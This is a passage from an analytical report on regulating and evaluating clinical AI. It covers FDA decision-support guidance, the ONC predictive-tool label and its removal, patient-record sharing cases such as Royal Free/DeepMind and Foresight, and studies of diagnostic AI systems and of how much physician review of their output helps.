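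Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who follow the FDA, note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither this guidance nor a companion document on wellness products specifically mentions AI. They also find it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment, which left doctors, hospitals and patients no formal chance to object beforehand. The obvious objection concerns automation bias. A single answer encourages a doctor to agree with it, as the single suggested grades did in Dratsch's mammography experiment, whereas a list of three possible diagnoses shows her that the question is open.

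Law firms disagree about how much has changed. Covington does not see a fundamental move towards deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. They are right about the text of the guidance, since the four criteria still stand, but the practical difference could be large for a company whose product gives one answer.

### Two products under both versions

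Under the 2022 guidance, a sepsis alert that analysed a patient's record and prompted her doctor to assess her at once was a device, because it supported a time-critical decision. It might also have failed the first criterion if it analysed repeated readings from a monitor, depending on whether those readings counted as a pattern.

Under the 2026 guidance, a sepsis alert is probably still a device, though for a different reason. The FDA removed most of its wording on time-critical decisions from the third criterion and added some to the fourth (National Law Review). The wording fits better there, because urgency reduces the time a doctor has to review the basis of a recommendation without changing what kind of recommendation it is. An alert that gives no reasons fails the fourth criterion regardless of urgency. A company selling Sepsis Watch as Duke designed it would struggle to claim the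 exemption because, according to its Model Facts sheet, the model gives no rationale.

A language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests one diagnosis would have counted as a device in 2022 because it gives a single answer. Today the FDA may use its discretion not to regulate the model if the patient has only one plausible diagnosis. That may be true of shingles when the notes describe a painful, blistering rash in a band on one side of the chest. But the woman who has been coughing for two months could have asthma, reflux, an infection or cancer, so a model that named just one of these would fall outside the FDA's discretion. Developers cannot know in advance which patients their product will be used for. To stay within the guidance, the product would have to recognise when several diagnoses are plausible and list them, which is part of the skill of diagnosis.

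The model would also have to meet the fourth criterion. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but they may not reflect how it arrived at that answer. That may matter less than it seems, because the statute requires the basis of the recommendation, and a doctor can check the stated reasons against the patient and the guideline without knowing how the model works. But she can't easily check for something the model left out. The guidance does not directly address medical chatbots, as the law firm Frier Levitt points out, so developers have to argue by analogy. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so the FDA's clearance of a language model for patients is better discussed with Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

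### A label for predictive tools, and its removal

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health records. Hospitals need certified records to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 99% of hospitals had them in 2024. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified records to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

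ONC wanted users to be able to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule would have made Epic's definition of sepsis easier to find and question, but it would not by itself have revealed the poor results at Michigan. Epic already gave customers an information sheet, which included the accuracy figures that the Michigan team could not reproduce.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and the whole AI label. It argued that nobody had shown that the label was clinically useful (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). ONC received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision support unchanged.

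ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It backed away from many of its proposals and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept its plan for the label. Developers must provide the 31 items and manage risk until 28 December 2026, when both duties end, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC relied partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information (National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). This is plausible, because a doctor with a deteriorating patient will not open a page of 31 entries, but developers also save money when the duty ends. The label was also useful to hospital committees, which need to know how the maker defined sepsis and which patients it tested the alert on when they decide whether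 to buy an alert or switch it off. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it has not promised new disclosure.

### What helps at the bedside

Much of this dispute is about what "transparency" means. It can mean disclosing how a model works, how well it performs on patients like the one being treated, or that someone used it. The fourth criterion of the Cures Act is closest to the first meaning. HTI-1 covered the first two, but neither does much about disclosing that a model was used.

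Information about the model's performance on similar patients is the most useful to a doctor who has just received an alert. In the test of Epic's second version, about 4% of the Michigan patients had sepsis, compared with 13% of those the model flagged. An alert roughly tripled the chance of sepsis but still left it unlikely, so it was a reason to examine the patient promptly but a poor reason to treat everyone flagged. The absence of an alert did not rule out sepsis, because the model missed four in ten cases at that threshold. Raw scores can also mislead. At Duke, only about one in five patients with a score above 60% had sepsis.

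Explaining how the model works helps mainly when the explanation points to something the doctor can check. "Her blood pressure has fallen and her lactate is rising" sends the doctor back to the patient, as the lung radiologists in Lebovitz's study went back to the scan, while a description of the algorithm does not. It also helps to know the model's inputs. If a score has risen because a colleague ordered antibiotics, it partly reflects the colleague's opinion, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion will be too confident.

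The doctor who receives an alert knows that AI was involved, but the one who takes over at midnight may not. She may see antibiotics on the chart and assume that somebody examined the patient and suspected sepsis, when a colleague prescribed them as a quick response to an alert. Noting the alert in the record would prevent that mistake and help anyone investigating an error later. The section on what patients are told covers whether the patient should also know.

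The most useful information, how many of a model's alerts will be right, is also the hardest to get from a maker because it depends on the hospital. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients as among MetroHealth's, and neither could have learned from a national label how many of its alerts would be right. To find out, a hospital has to run the model silently on its own patients, as Duke did, and count the correct alerts. Large university hospitals can do this, but a small hospital without a statistician will have to ask the seller for the figures. From 28 December, it will be able to insist on them only if its contract requires the seller to provide them.

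## Patient records: hospitals, GPs and the companies that train AI on them

A small hospital has little power over the company that sells it a sepsis alert, but any company building one needs hospital records to train the model, test it and check later whether it still works. Whoever controls patient records can therefore refuse to share them, set conditions or ask for something in return.

Data holders also owe patients confidentiality. In England, a hospital that wants to share identifiable records must comply with both confidentiality rules and data protection law. The Court of Appeal summarised the confidentiality rules in *Prismall v Google* (2024). Staff may assume that patients agree to sharing within the team that treats them, which is known as implied consent for direct care. For most other purposes, the hospital should ask the patient or use section 251 of the National Health Service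 Act 2006, which allows sharing without consent in specific circumstances. Data protection law places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, agreed to share records with Google. Google's AI company DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to alert staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In October the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people who had attended its hospitals or had blood tests in its laboratories over the previous five years. A live feed then added admissions, discharges, test orders and results, and sometimes typed notes from staff, until September 2017. The trust did not ask for patients'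 consent or use section 251, and patients did not know about the transfer.

The trust said it had relied on implied consent for direct care. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, pointed out to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the hospital was not yet using Streams (National Data Guardian, 2016). That December, she told the trust in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that, in her view, developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it, and that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. Under the trust's interpretation, a hospital could have given a company any record that might help to build a future treatment.

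The trust had a serious safety argument for testing Streams on real data, but that argument supports a much smaller transfer. Invented data may not reveal every fault, and doctors would have acted on what the app showed them. The trust defended the testing as a "safety-first approach", according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott*. DeepMind designed the app with invented data, and Google's evidence was that the later tests used the records of 200 to 300 patients. If so, the tests needed at most one in 5,000 of the records transferred. The patients' lawyers argued that DeepMind had used all 1.6 million, and the court did not settle the point. A working alert does need the history of anyone who might come to the hospital, but Streams did not go live until February 2017, 16 months after the first transfer.

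The contract also let Google and DeepMind use the records for more than patient care, including to develop abilities that might help their future business. They obtained ethical approval for a machine-learning project to predict kidney injury but did not pursue it. According to the companies, the dispute was about testing an app, and they had not yet trained a predictive model on the records.

In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. It found that the trust had not adequately told patients about the tests, according to its press release (WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017)), and it rejected the direct care argument. The trust had failed to comply with at least four of the law's eight principles, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017). The ICO had the trust sign an undertaking to change its practice. DeepMind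 (2017) accepted that it had made mistakes, but stressed that the trust had controlled the data throughout while DeepMind acted as its processor.

The ruling placed legal responsibility on the hospital. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* argues that the main failings would have been the same if the trust had tested the app without DeepMind. That is right about patients' lack of information and the direct care argument, but it leaves out the contract's commercial rights, which existed only because a company was involved.

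The disagreement about direct care continued after the ruling. Solicitors the trust hired to audit Streams concluded in May 2018 that testing could count as direct care and that the trust had not breached confidentiality. The National Data Guardian still disagreed. The trust stopped using Streams for kidney injury in about November 2019 and altogether by the end of January 2023.

### Why 1.6 million patients could not sue together

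Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He first sued under data protection law, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court ruled, in another case against Google, that each person in such a claim must prove financial loss, injury or distress. He then sued for misuse of private information.

English procedure lets one person represent others only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million patients therefore needed a realistic prospect of winning. Prismall's lawyers had to leave out anything that made some patients' claims stronger, such as a sensitive diagnosis, and argue the weakest claim in the group. The patient with that claim might be someone whose record contained only trivial details of a brief visit, which she had already made public.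 The High Court decided that such a patient had no realistic prospect of winning, and in May 2023 it struck out the whole claim.

The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, quotes its conclusion that a group claim of this kind "is always going to be very difficult to bring". The judges stressed that they had not decided whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that some might succeed if brought in time. But few people are likely to pay for a lawsuit over the transfer of a record that nobody published. The ICO's ruling changed how the trust handled data but gave the patients no compensation.

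### Foresight and the GPs

The records used to train the AI model Foresight never left the NHS. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can study records without taking them away. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to ChatGPT because Foresight learns from a patient's past events to predict the next one. The training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions.

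The stated purpose was to help clinicians and planners predict people's health after the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers hoped the forecasts would identify chances to treat people early, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. HDR UK's *New AI tool may offer insights into patients’ future health* gives the precision of an earlier version, trained on hospital records, as 68% and 76% for the next diagnosis in records from NHS trusts. Precision measures how often forecasts are right. The tests used past records, so they do not show that a forecast would help a patient.

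Foresight's training data included GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid research. GPs are the controllers of their patients' records, but once a practice has sent a copy to NHS England, other people decide who may use that copy. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, told Pulse that GPs had not known anyone was using the collected records to train an AI model.

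In June 2025 a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to pause Foresight and refer itself to the ICO. The college's chair said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its scope (RCGP (2025)). She also warned that the benefits of AI would suffer if patients lost trust in how the NHS handles their records. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

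NHS England replied that it had removed identifying details and that only approved researchers could see the data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records, the model or its outputs. Members of the public had helped to approve the research. The researchers also emphasised that both the model and the data stayed under NHS control (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

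These are good answers about security, but the GPs' main objection was about purpose. NHS England lists uses beyond Covid among the project's future aims, which implies that it regarded the work so far as Covid research. That view has some basis, since the pandemic affected the treatment of many other diseases. However, the model has learned to predict 40,000 types of event, and only rules about its use limit it to Covid. The GPs had good reason to say that this went further than they had agreed to.

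The campaign group medConfidential made a more detailed accusation in a complaint to the ICO that July, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), which argues that Foresight bypassed the usual review. Under NHS England's published procedure, requests for GP data go to a group that includes members from the BMA and RCGP, but the group's minutes do not mention Foresight. According to the complaint, the project instead came under a broad 2020 approval for research on Covid and heart disease, which let the charity Health Data Research UK approve individual projects itself. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025. Its own advisers then examined the charity's pending projects and did not support most of them.

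This is one side's account, though it relies largely on published minutes. NHS England describes the approval process as rigorous. Even medConfidential accepts that researchers could have done the project safely through the agreed procedure.

In July 2026, NHS England's project page, last edited a year earlier, still described Foresight as paused. The dispute over GP records has widened. In November 2025, MediFormatica relayed a report that the health department planned to open pandemic records to non-Covid research, despite doctors' concerns. The planned order's name, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that, unlike Foresight, it would cover people who had agreed to take part in studies. The department has since begun national discussions with GPs about how the NHS uses patient data (NHS England, *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers*, 2026).

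Palantir, a US firm that runs a data platform for NHS England, urged a minister to consider extending its software to GP records, which its contract excludes (UA.News' *Palantir lobbied to extend AI to GP records in Britain*, relaying the Guardian). The BMA opposed the idea because of the risk to patients' trust. GPs also have a professional interest in controlling the records, because their influence over national projects depends partly on it. In Abbott's terms, they are defending a jurisdiction as well as their patients' confidentiality.

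### Mayo Clinic and Microsoft

Some hospitals now want to own the AI models trained on their records. In June 2026 Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group in the United States, announced that it was developing a healthcare model with Microsoft, partly to enable earlier diagnosis. Mayo contributes medical expertise and de-identified patient records, and Microsoft provides engineering and computing. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinics, and Microsoft plans to sell other organisations access through its Azure cloud service. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, was at DeepMind in 2016 and received a copy of Caldicott's letter to the Royal Free.

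| | Royal Free and DeepMind | Foresight | Mayo Clinic and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the records | The trust, which shared them in identifiable form | GPs control their original records; NHS England holds the de-identified copy | Mayo supplies de-identified records |
| Control of the product | DeepMind developed the app for the trust | The model stays inside NHS England's system | Mayo owns the model; Microsoft distributes it |
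| Commercial benefit | Google and DeepMind could use the records to improve their future business prospects | The computing companies have no access to the model or its outputs | Mayo and Microsoft have not announced how they will share revenue |
| What patients could do beforehand | Nothing, because they did not know | Opt out through their GP, though without knowing about Foresight | Not covered in the announcement |

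Ownership gives Mayo more influence over what happens to the product than the Royal Free had. Mayo can presumably refuse uses it considers unsafe, although that depends on an unpublished contract. But ownership also gives Mayo a financial reason to use more of its patients' records, without giving those patients a vote.

### Doctors and developers who questioned the data together

A developer can have access to records under an agreement and still not know what the entries mean. Doctors at an NHS referral centre for pulmonary hypertension, a rare and serious disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, worked on that problem with a company's developers. About 7,000 people in the UK had a diagnosis in 2017, and nearly half of patients had waited more than a year after their first symptoms to be diagnosed. The team wanted an algorithm that would search hospital records and find likely cases earlier.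 Two researchers observed the centre's meetings and, in 2019, interviewed a clinician, a biomedical scientist and a data scientist from the project.

The team used national hospital data and the centre's own records. Hospitals code diagnoses differently, so a code in the national data did not reliably show who had the disease. Specialists at the centre agreed each diagnosis in a meeting, and the team treated those decisions as the correct answers. The clinician checked codes with a colleague and recorded whether they agreed. He and other doctors also told the developers which signs mattered and which diseases doctors might confuse with this one.

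One early model performed so well that the data scientist became worried. She asked the clinician and the biomedical scientist to examine its outputs, but did not tell them how accurate it was, so that a more realistic model would not disappoint them later. The clinician explained that results can be too good if the data include the code that doctors enter once they have diagnosed the disease, because the algorithm can read the diagnosis from the code. Antibiotic orders caused a similar problem in Epic's first sepsis model.

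Even with that code removed, records from the day before diagnosis would contain tests ordered by doctors who suspected the disease, so a correct prediction would come too late to help. Records from many years earlier might contain no sign of it. The team had to decide how long before diagnosis to cut off the records given to the algorithm, which required someone who knew how patients reach a specialist.

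The data scientist said that this work helped the clinicians trust the project. They did not need to follow every calculation, because they knew where the data came from and had seen the developers question good results. That is a better reason for trust than a polished explanation on a screen. Still, the evidence comes from three people at one centre, and the algorithm had not yet been fully validated. A doctor at another hospital would not have had the same experience and would need test results from her own patients. The interviews covered only professionals' trust, and patients whose records train an algorithm have no comparable chance to question its developers.

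### What say patients have

De-identification protects patients but does not give them a choice. For Foresight, this meant replacing names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code that still links each person's medical events, and the ICO treats such data as personal. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children, whose dates of giving birth are probably unique to her. Suppose 1,600 women give birth on one day, and each has a second child on a random day in one five-year period and a third on a random day in another. On average, about one other woman will share a given mother's first two dates, and the chance that anyone shares all three is about one in 2,000. A former partner who knew the dates and had access to the data could find the rest of her record.

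NHS England's director of data access, Michael Chapman, conceded that it is very hard to be completely certain nobody could recognise a person in such rich data, according to ZME Science. Foresight's safety therefore depends on who can enter the secure system and what they can take out.

Consent gives patients the clearest say, and the Royal Free could have asked for it. A hospital that needs 300 records to test an app can ask each patient, but asking 57 million people is much harder, and many would never reply. If people from some groups replied less often, the model might work less well for them, the same risk the woman with the cough faced. NHS England defends whole-population data partly because smaller collections often overlook minorities and rare diseases. Consent also covers only the decision to share. UK Biobank, which studies volunteers, still had to refer itself to the ICO in April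 2026 after a data breach (medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* (2026)).

For very large collections, an opt-out is more practical, but only if people know about the use and the opt-out applies to it. Patients who had opted out through their GP were not in the pandemic collection. Those who had used only the separate national opt-out were, because NHS England did not apply it to pandemic research. medConfidential accepts that exception for real pandemic work but doubts that Foresight qualified. In the MASAI breast screening trial, by contrast, women knew about the study from their invitation letters and very few opted out. People might refuse more often when a company wants their records, but the trial suggests that an honest notice need not ruin a dataset. (Surveys of patients' views on data come later, under what patients are told.)

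Public benefit is a good reason to use patient records, but someone other than the patient usually decides whether the benefit is large enough. Members of the public helped to approve Foresight, which gave a few people a say. Review by the professional group that should have examined it might have given GPs, and through them their patients, a say too. Neither process would let an individual patient refuse. For large de-identified collections, the fairest arrangement is probably independent review of each new purpose, together with public notice and an opt-out that works. For identifiable records and small tests, hospitals should normally ask patients first.

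Patients have to be notified before training, while they can still keep their records out of a model by objecting. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports that in October 2026 the ICO took the position that a model may itself contain personal data if someone could use it to single out a person, link her records or extract them. The ICO was examining general-purpose models from ten companies, but the same reasoning would apply to a model trained on health records. People have rights to object and to have their data erased, yet the ICO acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with the law. A patient who finds out after training may have no practical way to remove what the model learned from her record.

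## AI that diagnoses from conversation and records, and the doctor who signs

Researchers also use old hospital records to test whether AI can do a doctor's work from the first question to the admission order. These systems run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They question patients, choose medical tests and name a diagnosis, but their developers still want a doctor to approve the result. Recent studies cast doubt on how much that approval improves diagnostic accuracy.

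### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested their system, MIRA, on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA interviewed the patient by text chat, with a second language model playing the patient and answering only from the history in the real patient's notes. MIRA could then choose among more than 85,000 options for tests, drugs and procedures. When it ordered a blood test, the simulated record returned the real patient's result.

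MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 cases. On 311 of them, the researchers compared it with two groups of doctors who used the same chat and records. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these cases, a group of four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a group of four trainees and two board-certified physicians in 71.1%. MIRA missed only two of 148 appendicitis cases, but over a quarter of the pneumonia cases.

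Every patient in the test had one of the eight diseases, whereas an emergency department also sees people with other diseases or with nothing seriously wrong. The result therefore resembles a measure of sensitivity without one of specificity, and gives little information about false alarms. The researchers had also chosen patients whose emergency diagnosis matched the one at discharge, which left out people whose illness became clear only later in their stay.

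The simulated patients were unusually helpful because their answers came from discharge summaries, which a doctor had written after asking the right questions and learning what was wrong. When the researchers rephrased a question, the simulated patient gave a consistent answer 99% of the time. Few real patients who are frightened and in pain would be that consistent. Ferber and colleagues accept that real speech is less orderly, but point out that the doctors had the same simulated patients. Even so, the simulation put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, because they are used to seeing and touching the people they diagnose. They also ordered fewer blood tests than MIRA, perhaps partly because the software was unfamiliar. MIMIC-IV might also have been in the language model's training data, so Ferber and colleagues suggest treating MIRA's score as a possible upper limit.

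The researchers also tested MIRA's admission decisions on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and lung clots. It admitted every patient who needed hospital care, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home. In another test, changing the patient's sex lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. The drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. With only 80 cases, I think it is still unclear whether the patient's sex affects its accuracy.

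### AMIE with real patients

Google's system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), had also done well in simulations with actors playing the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with 100 real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. The research team included many Google employees.

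Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, and corrected any mistakes afterwards. The clinician who saw the patient received a transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

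AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55. This is a good result for a list that a doctor will read, considering that AMIE could not examine anyone or order a test. But if AMIE had given each patient only its first choice, 43 would have heard something other than the final diagnosis.

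AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnosis. For 52 patients no test confirmed it, so the reviewers relied on the opinion of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list before the appointment. Clinicians who had read the material said in 57% of their survey answers that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

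Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient, and usually of reading AMIE's interview first.

The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be many patients in a large health system. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Supervisors made three remarks to patients, one of them because AMIE had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one.

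Text also leaves out much of what doctors notice. Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* (2026) quotes experts on a separate comparison, in which a language model matched or beat doctors on several tasks, including some real emergency cases. That model also received only text, without the visual and auditory cues that doctors use. Our patient with the cough could type that she is a little breathless, but a doctor would hear whether she can finish a sentence.

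### Guardrailed AMIE: the doctor reviews later

Conversational AI saves no time if a physician must watch every chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that lets the doctor review the case afterwards.

1. AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. Once it has some possible diagnoses in mind, it asks questions to tell them apart, but does not reveal them.
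2. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for this particular patient.
3. AMIE reads its summary back to the patient, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. A third program drafts a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient.
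5. A physician opens the case when convenient, with the transcript, note and message side by side, and can edit the note and the message.
6. The physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

This is human-confirmed execution (A2) on Liu and Liu's scale, because a doctor must approve anything that amounts to a diagnosis before it reaches the patient.

Google tested this version on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Twenty early-career primary care doctors did the same job under the same rules, as did a second group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who in the United States often work under a doctor's supervision. Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians then rated the results.

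| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

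AMIE did better on most measures, but the test conditions favored it. Medical schools teach doctors to think about the diagnosis while they ask questions, but in this test doctors had to type everything and keep their thoughts from the patient. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the results probably underestimate clinicians and shouldn't be taken as a comparison of how the groups perform in practice.

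Doctors took about 40% less time to review one of AMIE's cases than doctors in an earlier study took to complete a full text consultation. The saving is useful but modest, and it comes from comparing two separate studies. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers found them hard to read and edit. To save more time, a clinic would have to let doctors read the notes less carefully.

The most troubling result is that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only four of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewers had no training in the task, could not question the patient, and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain. The reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and often added a warning or a safety step, which the rating of the diagnosis would not reflect. AMIE's drafts were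 also better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. These points count in the doctors' favour, but the study provides no evidence that their review made the diagnoses more accurate.

### When review makes a diagnosis more accurate

A little arithmetic explains how a competent doctor can make good software worse. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs, and spoils a share *o* of its right ones by overruling them. Review then adds (1 − *a*)*c* correct diagnoses and removes *ao*, so it improves accuracy only if

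(1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*.

If *a* is 0.88, roughly MIRA's score, and the doctor corrects 30% of the errors, then out of 1,000 patients the AI gets 120 wrong and the doctor puts 36 of those right. The AI gets the other 880 right, so the doctor improves the overall result only by changing fewer than 36 of those correct diagnoses, or about 4%, to wrong ones. Changing 2% gives a net gain of about 18 correct diagnoses, and changing 6% gives a net loss of about 17. The values of *c* and *o* are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for MIRA.

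| AI is right (*a*) | Errors per 1,000 patients | Errors the doctor corrects, if *c* is 30% | Review helps only if *o* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 12.9% |
| 88% | 120 | 36 | 4.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% |

As the AI improves, the doctor reviewing its diagnoses has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. A doctor whose reviews once made diagnoses more accurate can therefore make them less accurate a few years later, even if the doctor hasn't changed.

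The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If a doctor catches a heart attack the AI missed but wrongly changes another patient's diagnosis from "viral cough" to "bronchitis", the patients as a group are much better off. If each correction prevented ten times as much harm as each spoiled diagnosis caused, review would be worthwhile at any *o* below about 41%. Reviewers who add safety steps to AMIE's drafts may be making this trade deliberately. To help decide whether to keep the reviewer, a study therefore needs to record how serious the errors were as well as how often they occurred.

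Review would also be more useful if doctors saw only the doubtful cases. Suppose an AI could pick out 200 patients about whom it was right only 60% of the time. The doctor would correct 24 of the 80 errors, and review would do net harm only if the doctor also spoiled more than 20% of the 120 right answers. Jia, Evans and Porter favour this mixture, with the AI deciding some cases alone. But the AI must be able to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the study with real patients, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty fell in much the same way during a conversation whether or not its final list was right. A clinic that used falling uncertainty to choose which cases a doctor should see would leave many of the AI's errors unreviewed.

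### Doctors with AI, doctors without it, and AI alone

Studies that compare doctors alone, AI alone and doctors using AI show more clearly what happens when doctors review AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives median scores, apparently from the same trial, of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but physicians may well have the same difficulty benefiting from newer ones.

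The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. A hospital choosing only between doctors with AI and doctors without it should therefore usually expect the AI to help. According to epocrates, collaboration made results worse where the AI was already better than the person, so the case for removing the doctor arises only in those situations.

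Results from health care are similar. A meta-analysis of 52 studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Rajiva Gupta, a doctor writing in Hindustan Times, puts the gain at seven percentage points over clinicians alone and says that fewer than half of the teams did better than both. He seems to be describing the same analysis, but his figures are best treated as approximate because they come from an opinion column.

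The analysis also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Guardrailed AMIE is closer to a handover, since the doctor receives a finished diagnosis after the interview. This saves time because the doctor does not have to assess the patient from scratch, but a second opinion may be useful because it comes from a separate assessment.

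### The Kenyan trial

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases or simulations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to patients in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, treated 9,691 people at 16 clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the officers a language model that read their notes as they typed and offered advice, with a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. These officers could ignore its suggestions. The other 51 worked without it.

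Experts then examined 2,000 of the records. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients with AI.

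Outcomes stayed the same despite better records partly because only about 2% of treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Most patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up under any reasonable plan. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the diagnoses behind them. The trial found no difference in how often officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, and officers with AI identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes.

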